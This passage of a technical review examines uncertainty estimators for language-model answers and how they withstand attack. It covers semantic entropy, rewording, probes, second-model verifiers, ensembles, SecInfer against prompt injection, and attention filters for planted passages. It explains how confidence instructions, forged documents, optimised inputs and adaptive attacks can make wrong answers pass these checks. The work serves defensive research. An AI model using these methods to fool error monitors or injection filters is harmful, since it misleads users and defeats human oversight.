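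### What carries over to repeated sampling

Khanmohammadi and colleagues state that they did not attack estimators that compare several responses. Their results are still relevant to these estimators, to different degrees, because semantic entropy depends on the input only through the model's output probabilities.

The collapse of the internal classifiers carries over least to sampling-based estimates. In a stricter test, the researchers limited the change in the probabilities at each position of the answer to a KL divergence of at most 0.2 nats. For one classifier, 62 percent of the damage remained on average. For Gemma-3-12B, 83 to 93 percent remained, although its sampled answers differed from the original ones no more than two ordinary batches of samples differ from each other, so its semantic entropy would have barely changed. An attack on a model's internal states can therefore leave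 its samples almost unchanged, which is an advantage of sampling.

The token-probability result is more worrying, because the AUROC fell to 0.06 or lower in every combination and samples at temperature 1 follow the same probabilities. Keeping the most probable answer fixed still lets the other answers' probabilities change. The constraint required each token of the answer to exceed the next most likely token by at least 1 logit, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. For a one-token answer with a single alternative, an attacker could lower a correct answer's probability to 73%, which gives an entropy of 0.58. With two equally likely alternatives, the probability could fall to 58%, with 21% for each alternative. That gives an entropy of 0.98, which is above the 0.7 threshold, so the answer would be flagged.

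An attack could also lower the entropy. Suppose a wrong answer leads its only rival 60 to 40, which gives an entropy of 0.67. If the attack adds 3 logits to the lead, the split becomes about 97 to 3 and the entropy drops to 0.14. A shift of 3 is plausible because the attacks changed leads by 1.6 to 7.2 logits on average. These calculations apply to very short answers. The effect is harder to predict in longer ones, where samples can branch at many points and the grouping step adds its own errors.

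The study's only test of self-consistency under attack is weak evidence that the method is robust. The researchers applied one fixed pattern of changes to every image and compared it with random noise of the same size. Self-consistency confidence, computed from 40 samples at temperature 0.7 on Gemma-3-12B, did about as well under the pattern as under the noise, but its AUROC was only 0.55 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. The pattern was evidently weak, since it also did no more harm than noise to the internal classifiers, which the image-by-image attack defeated. The researchers did not try an image-by-image attack on self-consistency.

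### An independent model as the check

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also had a second, separately trained model judge whether the answer was correct, given the image and question. They varied how much access the attacker had to this verifier. The table averages nine pairings of answering model and verifier, and leaves out three others in which a software mismatch weakened the strongest attack.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
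|---|---|
| No attack | 0.69 |
| No access (the attack targets the answering model) | 0.59 |
| Accept-or-reject decisions only | 0.62 |
| Numerical scores | 0.50 |
| Full access, including gradients | 0.22 |

An attacker without access to the verifier degraded its performance only modestly, while the answering model's own readout scored about 0.05 on the same images. However, the verifier was not very accurate even before the attack, and an attacker with full access reversed its ranking too.

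The differences between 0.59 and 0.62 are within chance, so seeing only the decisions gave the attacker no measurable advantage. Seeing the numerical scores did help, so an operator can make a verifier harder to attack by returning only the decision. The answers that best survived such attacks were those with the most confident initial scores, so a stronger verifier should also be harder to fool.

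## Estimators that vary the question or widen the sampling

An operator without a second model to check the first can still make the first model's samples harder to manipulate. The estimators described so far take all their samples from one prompt, so a phrase that sways the model affects every sample. Some newer estimators sample answers to several phrasings of the question and measure agreement across all of them. Others keep the question fixed and change the model or its system prompt so that the samples vary more.

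### Agreement across wordings

The basic algorithm adds two steps to semantic entropy. A language model, often the one under test, first rewrites the question several times without changing its meaning, and a filter removes versions whose meaning has changed too much. The model under test then answers each remaining version several times, and the program pools all the answers before it groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy.

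The formula that split uncertainty for retrieved documents also works with the wording W in their place:

H(Y) = H(Y | W) + I(Y; W)

Ten answers sampled from one wording of a question estimate the entropy for that wording only. Pooling samples across several wordings also captures the mutual information I(Y; W), which measures how much the answer Y depends on the wording W.

Suppose someone adds an instruction to the sotorasib question telling the model to sound confident, and this changes the usual 7/2/1 split of answers to 9/1 in favour of the wrong answer, G12D. The operator's three rewordings leave the instruction out, and the system draws ten answers to each version. The numbers in the table are invented.

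| Situation | Pooled answers | Semantic entropy | Outcome at 0.7 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction present, original wording only | 9/1 | 0.33 | accepted |
| Instruction in the original, absent from three rewordings | 30/7/3 | 0.72 | flagged |
| Forged passage in all four versions, 9/1 in each | 36/4 | 0.33 | accepted |
| Right answer, but two rewordings ask something else | 20/10/10 | 1.04 | flagged |

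In the second row, the rewordings show that the certainty depended on one phrase. The margin is small because the tampered version still supplies a quarter of the samples. If the operator left that version out, the entropy would return to 0.80. In the third row, every version carries the same passage and gets the same answers, so I(Y; W) is 0 and the extra 30 samples add no information. In the fourth row, the operator itself causes false doubt, since one rewording might ask which cancer the drug treats and another which company makes it.

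Rewording can also fail when the instruction has the most effect on the answer. If the model answered G12D every time with the instruction and G12C every time without it, the pooled answers would split 30/10, and their entropy of 0.56 would be low enough to pass. An operator can catch this case by checking whether the displayed answer matches the most common answer across wordings.

A careful rewriter also preserves the claims in a question. If the question includes the claim that an oncologist has confirmed G12D, every faithful rewording will include it too and put the same pressure on the model.

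Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason for rewording that shows the same limit. They treat the true answer as a function f* of the question and the model's answer as another function, f̂. They then move the question by small random amounts of size σ in directions that leave the true answer unchanged, and show that

Var[f̂] ≈ σ² · ‖∇f̂‖² · sin²θ

Here ∇f̂ is the gradient, the direction in which the model's answer changes fastest, and θ is the angle between it and the gradient of f*. A large variance means the model responds to differences that should not matter. But if the model's error is a constant c, so that f̂ = f* + c, the two gradients are equal and the variance is 0. A forged passage that shifts the answers to all versions of the question equally therefore adds no variance, and neither does a self-consistent error that persists when the question is reworded.

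### What rewording adds on ordinary questions

*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three rewordings of the question with eight samples each. It keeps a rewording only if its embedding is similar enough to the original's to preserve the meaning but different enough to be a real change. It also replaces the grouping step with one that merges identical answers, then answers with very similar embeddings, and uses an entailment model for the rest. Finally, it reconsiders borderline pairs and keeps a change if it makes the clusters clearly more coherent.

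They tested two models on 500 questions from each of two datasets. The table gives AUROC with the two changes applied separately and together. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset that supplies a passage with each question, and Tong and colleagues withheld the passage in some tests.

| Questions and model | Semantic entropy | Rewording only | New grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
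| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| SQuAD without passage, Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD without passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD with passage, Llama-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD with passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Rewording alone changed AUROC by −0.01 on average, while the new grouping alone raised it by 0.07. When there was no passage, adding rewording to the new grouping raised AUROC by about 0.05 for Qwen and did almost nothing for Llama. When the passage was present, it did not help either model. This is expected if all versions share the text that determines the answer, but wrong answers were rare in this setting, so the figures are noisy.

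The new grouping also risks errors on questions like the sotorasib one. Two sentences that differ only in "G12C" and "G12D" may well have an embedding similarity above the 0.92 cut-off, and the program would then merge them before the entailment model could compare them.

Song and colleagues' own estimator, Inv-Entropy, uses rewordings in a different way. ChatGPT writes nine new versions of a question, and the model under test answers each of the ten versions several times. The program scores the similarity of every pair of questions and every pair of answers, and uses the scores as the probabilities of a two-step random walk. The walk starts at the answer to question i, moves to a similar answer, and then moves from that answer's question to a similar question. Let pᵢ be the probability that it ends at question i. The score is

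S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The program averages S over many random selections of one answer per question. The name refers to the direction of the calculation, which measures how widely the questions vary given an answer.

The score depends on how different the rewordings are. If each pair of the ten questions has similarity 0.5, where a question has similarity 1 to itself, the formula gives 2.30 when all ten answers are identical and 3.10 when they are unrelated. At similarity 0.9, the upper figure drops to 2.43, and at 1 the score is 2.30 whatever the model answers. So when the rewordings are near-copies, the score hardly changes with the answers. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues got a higher AUROC when they replaced ChatGPT's rewordings with more varied ones from a search program that swaps and deletes words.

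On GPT-3.5-Turbo, Inv-Entropy beat semantic entropy on all five question sets, by 0.04 to 0.26 AUROC. It scored 0.79 against 0.58 on TriviaQA and 0.78 against 0.52 on MMLU. Part of the TriviaQA gap comes from the temperature setting discussed earlier, which lowered semantic entropy's score. A version without the reversed calculation did just as well on TriviaQA but lost nearly all of its advantage on science questions and Natural Questions.

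Another baseline looks wrong. Kernel Language Entropy scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on every question set, far worse than guessing (0.5), though other studies rank it above semantic entropy. Scores consistently below 0.5 usually mean that someone reversed the estimator's sign. The comparison with semantic entropy may still be sound, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

### Agents that compare their answers

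DiverseAgentEntropy, the method in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024), gives each of five copies of one model, called agents, a different question that requires the same fact. One agent gets the original question, one gets a rewording, and the other three get questions from other angles. For "What's the city flower of Shanghai?", one such question was about the flower's role in the city's conservation efforts.

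Each agent answers its own question and then the original one. In each round, an agent sees the question and latest answer of another agent that disagrees with it, and either keeps or revises its own answer. The exchange ends when all agents agree, when none has changed its answer for two rounds, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. An agent's final answer gets the weight

w = (R − r + 1) / Σ (R − r + 1)

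where R is the number of rounds and r is how often that agent changed its answer. The score is the entropy of the weighted answers. Suppose that after three rounds three agents have held to G12C throughout, one has held to G12D, and one has switched twice and ended on G12D. The first four get 4/18 each and the last gets 2/18. G12C then has a share of 0.67 and the entropy is 0.64, compared with 0.67 under equal weights.

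Feng and colleagues compared their estimator with six others on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. Five of the others sample one question repeatedly, and the sixth has the model judge its own answer. Averaged over the two models, their estimator's AUROC was higher than the best rival's by 0.038 on less popular PopQA questions, 0.075 on FreshQA (questions about current facts) and 0.052 on TruthfulQA. Most of the gain on PopQA and FreshQA came from Claude. For that model, their estimator scored 0.95 against 0.89 for semantic entropy on PopQA, and 0.84 against 0.69 on FreshQA. Its TruthfulQA scores for the two models were only 0.62 and 0.59.

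DiverseAgentEntropy makes about 25 calls to the model per question, while the sampling baselines drew five answers. Semantic entropy detects fewer wrong answers when it has fewer samples, so computing it from 25 samples would have made the comparison fairer.

The experiments do show that a model can get one wording of a question wrong even when it knows the answer. Among questions on which all five agents eventually agreed on the right answer, an average of 19 percent of their first answers were wrong, and on TruthfulQA about 31 percent were. Feng and colleagues examined 45 such cases and found that the most common cause was a large change in wording. In 20 percent, the added context was more closely associated with a different answer, so asking from new angles also introduces errors.

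Discussion between agents can also create false certainty. Feng and colleagues tested five agents on 50 questions with false premises that the models could not answer. The agents never reached agreement on 36 percent of them and agreed on "I don't know" for 54 percent. On the other 10 percent, one firmly convinced agent persuaded the other four to accept a wrong answer. The five final answers then have an entropy of 0, although the agents started out disagreeing.

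They also tested what happens when one agent always gives the most plausible wrong answer or always replies "I don't know". Performance fell slightly in both cases, and less for Claude. This test is the closest to an attack in the three studies of varied questions, but it is mild because the other four agents had clean prompts. A forged passage in the shared input would reach all five agents. The weighting would then favour the attacker, since an agent that always follows the passage gets the highest weight.

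### Rephrasing and reasoning models

The models in those three studies mostly date from 2023 to 2025, and all but one answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, September 2026) tested four models that do reason at length first: Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1-32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The three question sets covered graduate-level subjects, very hard expert questions, and guesses about the writers of synthetic online posts. Each method drew ten samples per question, and the confidence score was based on self-consistency.

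Rephrasing the question between samples did little better than repeating it, lowering expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 3.1 percent. Across 36 combinations of model, question set and measure, rephrasing was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three. Stated confidence was significantly better in none of them.

Biéchy and colleagues trace this to reinforcement learning, which narrows the range of a model's answers. In the formula given earlier for preference training, a larger β means less narrowing. In the example there, β was 0.5 and the probability of the favoured answer rose from 0.6 to 0.92. With β = 1, it would rise only to 0.80, and the entropy would be 0.50 instead of 0.29. Biéchy and colleagues define a relaxation as a change to the prompt that makes a trained model behave as if β had been larger.

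They prove that relaxation lowers ECE under certain conditions. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. If training was aggressive, the most probable answer is also the one with the highest expected reward, so a larger β lowers its probability. A moderate relaxation keeps that answer the most probable, so accuracy stays the same while confidence drops towards it.

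The guarantee is strict only with unlimited samples. For K samples and M possible answers, it has an error term of order √(log M / K). With ten samples and ten options, the square root is 0.48, which is larger than most calibration errors, so the theorem guarantees little about the experiment. The theorem also assumes that some prompt change acts as a relaxation, which no one can check directly without the model's training history.

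To look for one, the researchers presented the same harmless questions in three kinds of unusual formatting. The best lowered ECE by 15.8 percent and the second by 13.8 percent, and neither significantly reduced accuracy. The second was significantly better than plain repetition in 18 of the 36 combinations. The third lowered ECE by only 2.9 percent, about as much as rephrasing. The two effective kinds also raised the entropy of the answers by 65 and 48 percent and made the written reasoning vary more between samples, as a relaxation should.

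ECE can fall without the score getting better at picking out wrong answers. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and reports 0.9 confidence for every answer, its ECE is 0.2. Reporting 0.8 instead would halve the ECE but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, depends partly on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it improved by less than 5 percent.

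Biéchy and colleagues checked whether the formatting merely adds noise. On GSM8K, where the models were about 95 percent accurate and had good reason to be confident, the formatting did not significantly worsen accuracy or ECE, but random noise did. None of these tests included tampered questions. Providers may also train future models to ignore such formatting, which would remove the benefit.

### Which changes to a prompt move the samples

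In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee separated two kinds of prompt change. They had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions in the role of a described person, 50 times for each of 100 pairs of person and question. With a fixed prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the pairs.

They then varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description, which altered the content the model read but kept the question the same. Entropy rose by 0.417 nats, from 0.145 to 0.562. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words raised it by 0.002 on average, and increasing the temperature from 1 to 1.5 raised it by only 0.069.

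The pattern held when four open models answered five open-ended questions, such as which policy should come first. Rephrasing the questions raised entropy by 0.98 nats on average, while changing the spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.01. The increase from rephrasing was largest where the fixed prompt had produced the most uniform answers.

An operator or attacker who randomises only the layout of a prompt will therefore get the same ten samples back, which fits the earlier finding that most estimators withstand a typo or two. Reordering options or rewriting questions has much more effect, whether the operator or an attacker does it.

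Opinion questions have no right answer, so these results do not show whether the added variety occurs mainly in wrong answers. Jang and colleagues found that it reduced the distance between the pooled answers and those of real survey respondents by 21 percent, so the variety is more than noise. But for a factual question with one right answer, spreading a model's answers to match a population's would be a defect.

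### Training a model to vary its answers

Post-training narrows the range of a model's outputs, and prompt changes work around this. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, try to reverse the narrowing by fine-tuning the model. They found that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical outputs on about 12 percent of the SQuAD questions it got wrong. Semantic entropy can't detect these errors.

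One of their two methods trains the model on several answers to each question that are worded differently but mean the same thing. The other uses preference training to teach the model to prefer a varied list of equivalent answers to a repetitive one. Neither teaches the model to give conflicting facts. They hope that a model with more ways to begin an answer will still reach the same fact when it knows the answer, but reach different ones when it is guessing.

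After the first kind of training, semantic entropy rose for all answers but more for wrong ones. With the threshold set to pass 80 percent of right answers, the share of wrong answers that passed fell from 33.7 to 19.0 percent on Natural Questions and from 30.3 to 22.4 percent on SQuAD.

Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers explains part of the improvement. Averaged over three models and three question sets, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.71 before any training, 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.75 after fine-tuning on varied answers and 0.76 after both varied methods in turn. Training on varied answers lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, where Llama's fell from 69 to 61 percent. After preference training alone, Llama's accuracy was 70 percent.

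When a model loses accuracy, the AUROC for detecting its errors can rise because the new errors are guesses that are easy to detect. Li and colleagues address this by testing whether the trained model's entropy predicts the original model's errors, and report that it does. They didn't test the trained models with false passages or misleading instructions. Training on question-and-answer pairs doesn't train a model to judge whether a document is reliable, so there is little reason to expect its sampled answers to disagree more when a forged document is present.

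### Sampling under several system prompts

One design in this family, *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has faced determined attackers, though it is meant to protect the answer and produces no uncertainty score. It defends against prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or file gives the model instructions that replace the user's task. Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that majority voting over repeated samples fails here because it assumes that errors are independent. The injected text pushes every sample towards the same wrong task, and the majority may carry it out.

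SecInfer draws five responses, each under a system prompt picked at random from a set that guides the model through different styles of reasoning. It then selects one by how well it fits the user's task. If the task has a fixed list of answers, SecInfer discards responses not on the list and takes the most common of the rest. For open tasks, it groups the responses by their embeddings, and a judge model picks the group that best matches the user's instruction. In one example, four of the five responses followed the attacker's instructions, and SecInfer still chose the fifth.

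Liu and colleagues tested SecInfer on four models and six kinds of user task, against seven existing attacks and six they designed to defeat it, some of which tried to mislead the judge. With SecInfer in place, the existing attacks almost never succeeded, and when there was no attack, performance was about the same as without the defence.

The sampling half of this design could supply answers directly to an uncertainty estimator. Varied system prompts might lead some samples to disregard a forged passage, restoring the disagreement that is lost with a single prompt. The gain would be small if few samples did so. When one of five answers is G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is 0.50 and the system accepts the wrong answer, G12D.

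SecInfer can do better than the count because its second half judges what each response is about. This does not help against a false fact. G12C and G12D both answer the question, so a judge that checks only whether a response fits the task cannot choose between them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails similarly in their own setting if the attacker's task and the user's task share the same fixed list of answers.

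The filter would help more against false doubt. Suppose injected text causes two of ten samples to contain an advertisement and two to contain a refusal, while the other six give the right answer. The entropy is 0.95, and the system flags the answer. Discarding the four irrelevant responses would lower the entropy to 0. But the same filter could also remove genuine "I don't know" responses and create false certainty, so an operator should record how many responses it discards and treat a high number as a separate warning.

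An attacker who knows that an operator varies the wording or the system prompt can look for text that works across all the variations, much as Khanmohammadi and colleagues adapted their attack to get past averaging over noisy images. SecInfer's answers have held up in six tests against such adaptive attacks, but neither the rewording estimators nor the unusual formatting has been tested this way. An attacker who uses a forged passage may not need to adapt it, because it already appears beside every version of the question.

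## Estimators that add evidence from outside the samples

Methods that reword the question still measure agreement, and a forged passage can make the answers to every version agree. Other estimators add information not found in the text of the ten answers, such as the probabilities behind the words, the model's internal states, a second model's assessment or the influence of each retrieved passage. This should help most when all ten answers have the same meaning and semantic entropy is 0. Most of the experiments used unaltered questions, so they measure how much each signal adds in ordinary use but not how well it withstands an attack.

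### Token probabilities of the sampled answers

Suppose two models each answer G12D in all ten samples. One gives that answer with probability 0.99. The other gives it with probability 0.80, so it had an 11 percent chance of producing ten matching samples. Entropy estimated from the answer counts is 0 for both models. If each model has only one alternative answer, the true entropies calculated from token probabilities are 0.06 and 0.50. Token probabilities can therefore reveal when samples agree by chance, but they can't distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one when the model gives both with equally high probability.

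Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested this evidence on seven question sets and four models, including GPT-5.4, in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). Depending on the question set, all the samples formed a single cluster for 39 to 99 percent of the questions the model got wrong. Some of these clusters probably hide real disagreement, because the researchers grouped answers by embedding similarity. In one of their examples, a wrong answer differs from the right one only in the year of a date, which may barely change the embedding.

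Their simplest score, TopK, needs no further model calls:

U = (1/N) Σ Hᵢ + Var(ℓᵢ)

Hᵢ is the average entropy over the most probable tokens at each position of answer i, and ℓᵢ is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose. Among the single-cluster questions, the median score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven sets, but between 21 and 56 percent of the wrong answers scored below the median right answer.

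Pawar and colleagues also tested three ways of combining the two kinds of evidence. CoCoA, an earlier method, multiplies the uncertainty of the displayed answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. Gated uses semantic entropy when the samples form several clusters and a classifier trained on token probabilities when they form only one. Stacked trains one classifier on both kinds of evidence and uses it for every question. The table gives AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini, with one variant each of CoCoA and Stacked.

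| Question set | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Stacked had the best or tied-best score in 11 of 26 combinations of model and question set, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. With at most 200 questions per set, many of the gaps between scores could be due to chance. Stacked also needs labelled answers to the same kind of question.

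The combined estimators also have weak points. CoCoA multiplies by the dissimilarity between the samples and the displayed answer, so its score is close to 0 whenever they closely match, even if the model's wording was improbable. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, which reduces TopK to its second term. That term measures variance between answers, so ten identical texts should also score about 0.

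Gated's formula can make a wrong answer look safer when an attacker adds disagreement among the samples. Suppose all ten samples give the same wrong answer and the token classifier gives it a 0.8 probability of being wrong. If an attacker gets one sample to say something else, Gated switches to its entropy branch, where a 9/1 split scores only 0.33, or 0.53 with a correction for unseen answers.

Token evidence is also easy to influence directly. Probability-based scores degraded the most when Bakman and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be confident. The false statements that Fastowski and colleagues inserted barely changed average token entropy. Token evidence can mislead even without an attack, as Pishehvar and colleagues found that token confidence did worse than chance in four measurements on synthetic arithmetic.

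Lowering the temperature from 1.2 to 0.5 reduced the average AUROC of the Stacked variants from 0.71 to 0.63 on HotpotQA but raised it from 0.46 to 0.70 on ambiguous questions.

### Classifiers that predict correctness

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, using the state just before the model starts writing. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions, and combined the probe with discrete semantic entropy from ten samples.

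They explain why entropy alone cannot meet a strict safety target. Suppose an operator wants at most 5 percent of accepted answers to be wrong and looks for a threshold that achieves this on test questions. If the samples agree completely on 60 of 100 questions and 12 of those answers are wrong, even the strictest threshold accepts all 60, because they all score 0. The error rate among accepted answers then cannot go below 20 percent unless the system refuses every question. An attacker who makes more wrong answers unanimous raises this minimum. The probe can help because it gives different scores to questions that tie at 0. For Qwen3-4B, many questions had an entropy of 0, and the probe often gave higher risk scores to the wrong answers among them.

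The gain depends on the model. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy alone. That is true of the entropy methods they tested that need less computation, but their results are less favourable for semantic entropy. Across the 12 pairs of model and question set, adding the probe raised semantic entropy's AUROC in only five and brought the actual error rate closer to the target in only five. Each test set had about 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

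A probe that uses the state before the first answer token doesn't depend on the sampling temperature or on how a program groups the answers, but it does depend on everything in the prompt, including an instruction to be confident or a forged passage. No experiment described so far shows whether a correctness probe trained on ordinary questions can detect an answer copied from a forgery. However, optimised changes to an image reversed the rankings of such classifiers in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attacks.

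Probes also adapt less well than semantic entropy to new kinds of question. Bakman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and measured the average gap between the share of wrong answers a threshold was meant to catch and the share it caught. With thresholds set on other TriviaQA questions, the gap was 0.04 for semantic entropy and 0.05 for a probe. With thresholds set on arithmetic problems, it was 0.07 for semantic entropy and 0.14 for the probe.

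### A second model

A model's internal states may contain little trace of a mistake it makes every time, so Tan and colleagues add the states of a second model. They found that self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions for which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

The second model, or verifier, processes the question and the first model's answer but generates no text. A probe trained on its internal states gives a score s_V, and a probe on the first model's states gives s_M. The final score is a weighted average:

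score = (1 − λ)·s_M + λ·s_V

The researchers choose λ on validation questions. AUROC on self-consistent errors, averaged over four answering models and two question sets, rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When they trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

The next table shows how the choice of verifier affects the result for science questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered. The first model's own probe scored 0.825.

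| Verifier | Probe on verifier only | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The large verifiers accounted for nearly all of the combined performance. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight λ was 1, which ignores the first model's probe. The small verifiers were slightly worse than that probe, but combining the two still improved performance, so their mistakes must partly differ from the probe's.

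A forged document removes this advantage if both models receive it, because either model may then repeat the document's error. An operator could show the verifier only the question and the answer. The forgery would then not affect the verifier, but the verifier would also wrongly doubt correct answers that depend on documents newer than its training data. This arrangement also shields the verifier from an instruction to sound confident, unless the instruction changes the answer. Optimised inputs remain a threat, since the separate verifier that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested failed once the attacker had full access to it.

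### Many scores in one

Bakman and colleagues also combined all their estimators into one score. Averaging the raw scores worked badly because their scales differ. On GSM8K with Llama, the average had a PRR of 0.44, while the best single estimator had 0.72. Rescaling each score using 100 labelled questions fixed most of the problem. The largest gain was on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, where the average of the rescaled scores reached 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single estimator. The most reliable combination converted each score to a probability that the answer was correct and fitted a linear model to those probabilities. It beat the best single estimator by 0.03 to 0.04 in three of four tests and tied in the fourth.

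The researchers tested these ensembles only on ordinary prompts, so it is unknown whether an average resists the confident instruction that hurt many of its members. Simple statistics suggest that it would resist only partly. If K rescaled scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With ρ = 0.5 and K = 19, the variance of the average is 0.53, so its standard deviation is 0.73. An attack that shifts each of the seven probability-based scores by one standard deviation would move the average by 7/19, or 0.37, which is half of the average's standard deviation. At least under these invented numbers, the ensemble halves the effect of the attack but does not remove it.

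*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on 31 signals, including semantic entropy, similarities between embeddings, agreement between a direct answer and a step-by-step one, and stability when the question is rephrased. All the signals come from one model, Mistral-7B, although the subtitle mentions cross-model detection. On a mixture of seven question sets, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone.

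Much of that gain may come from recognising the type of question. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27 percent on yes-or-no questions to 85 percent on questions that require several steps. Calculated from the published counts, a score based only on which set a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.78. This is approximate because the counts add up to 6,017 questions, not the stated 7,617. Bera and colleagues rescaled the signals within each set, which removes differences in average between sets but may leave other traces of the source. When they trained and tested on one set at a time, AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.75.

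To control for this problem, Pishehvar and colleagues recommend scoring the difficulty of the question by itself. On a synthetic arithmetic test, a rule based on the number of digits and operations matched semantic entropy almost exactly. On GSM8K, semantic entropy did much better than question difficulty, so it added information there. Any ensemble needs the same control before its AUROC counts as evidence about the model's answers.

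### Checking which passage drove the answer

The most direct evidence of forged documents is how much each retrieved passage influences the answer. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) reason that one false passage among ten must have unusual influence to override the other nine. They estimate influence from attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They add up the attention from the answer's tokens to each passage, then convert the sums into percentages. In some versions, they count only the five or ten tokens with the most attention, so that a long passage doesn't get a higher percentage just because of its length.

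If all ten passages receive equal attention, each gets 10 percent and the variance of the percentages is 0. When the variance exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest share. It repeats this until the variance no longer exceeds 26.2 or it has removed a preset fraction of the passages. If nine passages share the rest of the attention equally, the variance reaches the limit when the tenth gets about 25 percent.

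The researchers tested the filter with five models, using 100 questions per question set and one planted passage in ten. The planted passage either made a false claim or contained an instruction to give the wrong answer. Averaged over three question sets and both attacks, the filter cut the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer from 26 to about 7 percent. The worst case was a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on Natural Questions, where the planted instruction succeeded 33 percent of the time without the filter and 19 to 29 percent with it. The filter also lowered accuracy on untouched documents by 4 to 6 points on average.

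Choudhary and colleagues then attacked their own filter. They optimised the false passage to produce the wrong answer while keeping the attention evenly spread. These attacks succeeded up to 35 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the time on the multiple-choice set, though each set had only 20 questions. Each attack took up to 10,000 seconds and required access to the model's internals and the exact text of the other nine passages, so the researchers consider these attacks a limit case rather than a practical threat.

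The filter's assumptions matter more for an ordinary attacker. It works only if false passages are a minority and at least two genuine passages support the right answer. With its preset fraction at a tenth, it removes at most one passage in ten, but Su and colleagues found four planted passages among the top ten results for one query. When only one genuine passage contains the right answer, the filter may remove it, because it will also attract unusual attention.

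The filter produces no uncertainty score, but an operator could run it before sampling. If it removes a forged passage about sotorasib and the remaining nine don't mention the drug's target, the model answers from memory. The samples again split 7/2/1, and the system flags the answer. If removing a passage changes the answer, that is also useful evidence that the answer depended on a single source.

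### How the designs compare

In the next table, "measured" means that an experiment tested this kind of change on this kind of estimator, whether or not the change was malicious. "Reasoned" means that the entry is a prediction based on how the estimator works, and "unknown" means that the evidence described so far supports neither label.

| Design | Confidence instructions | False documents | Low temperature | Split clusters | Optimised inputs |
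|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain semantic entropy | Measured: weakens | Reasoned: fails | Measured: weakens | Reasoned: false doubt | Reasoned: vulnerable |
| Graded similarity | Measured: holds up better | Reasoned: fails | Reasoned: weakens | Reasoned: partly resists | Unknown |
| Varied questions | Measured: holds up better | Reasoned: fails | Reasoned: partly resists | Reasoned: false doubt | Unknown |
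| Token evidence | Measured: weakens most | Measured: mostly misses them | Measured: mixed | Reasoned: resists if used alone | Measured: fails |
| Probes | Measured: weakens | Unknown | Reasoned: unaffected | Reasoned: unaffected | Measured: fails |
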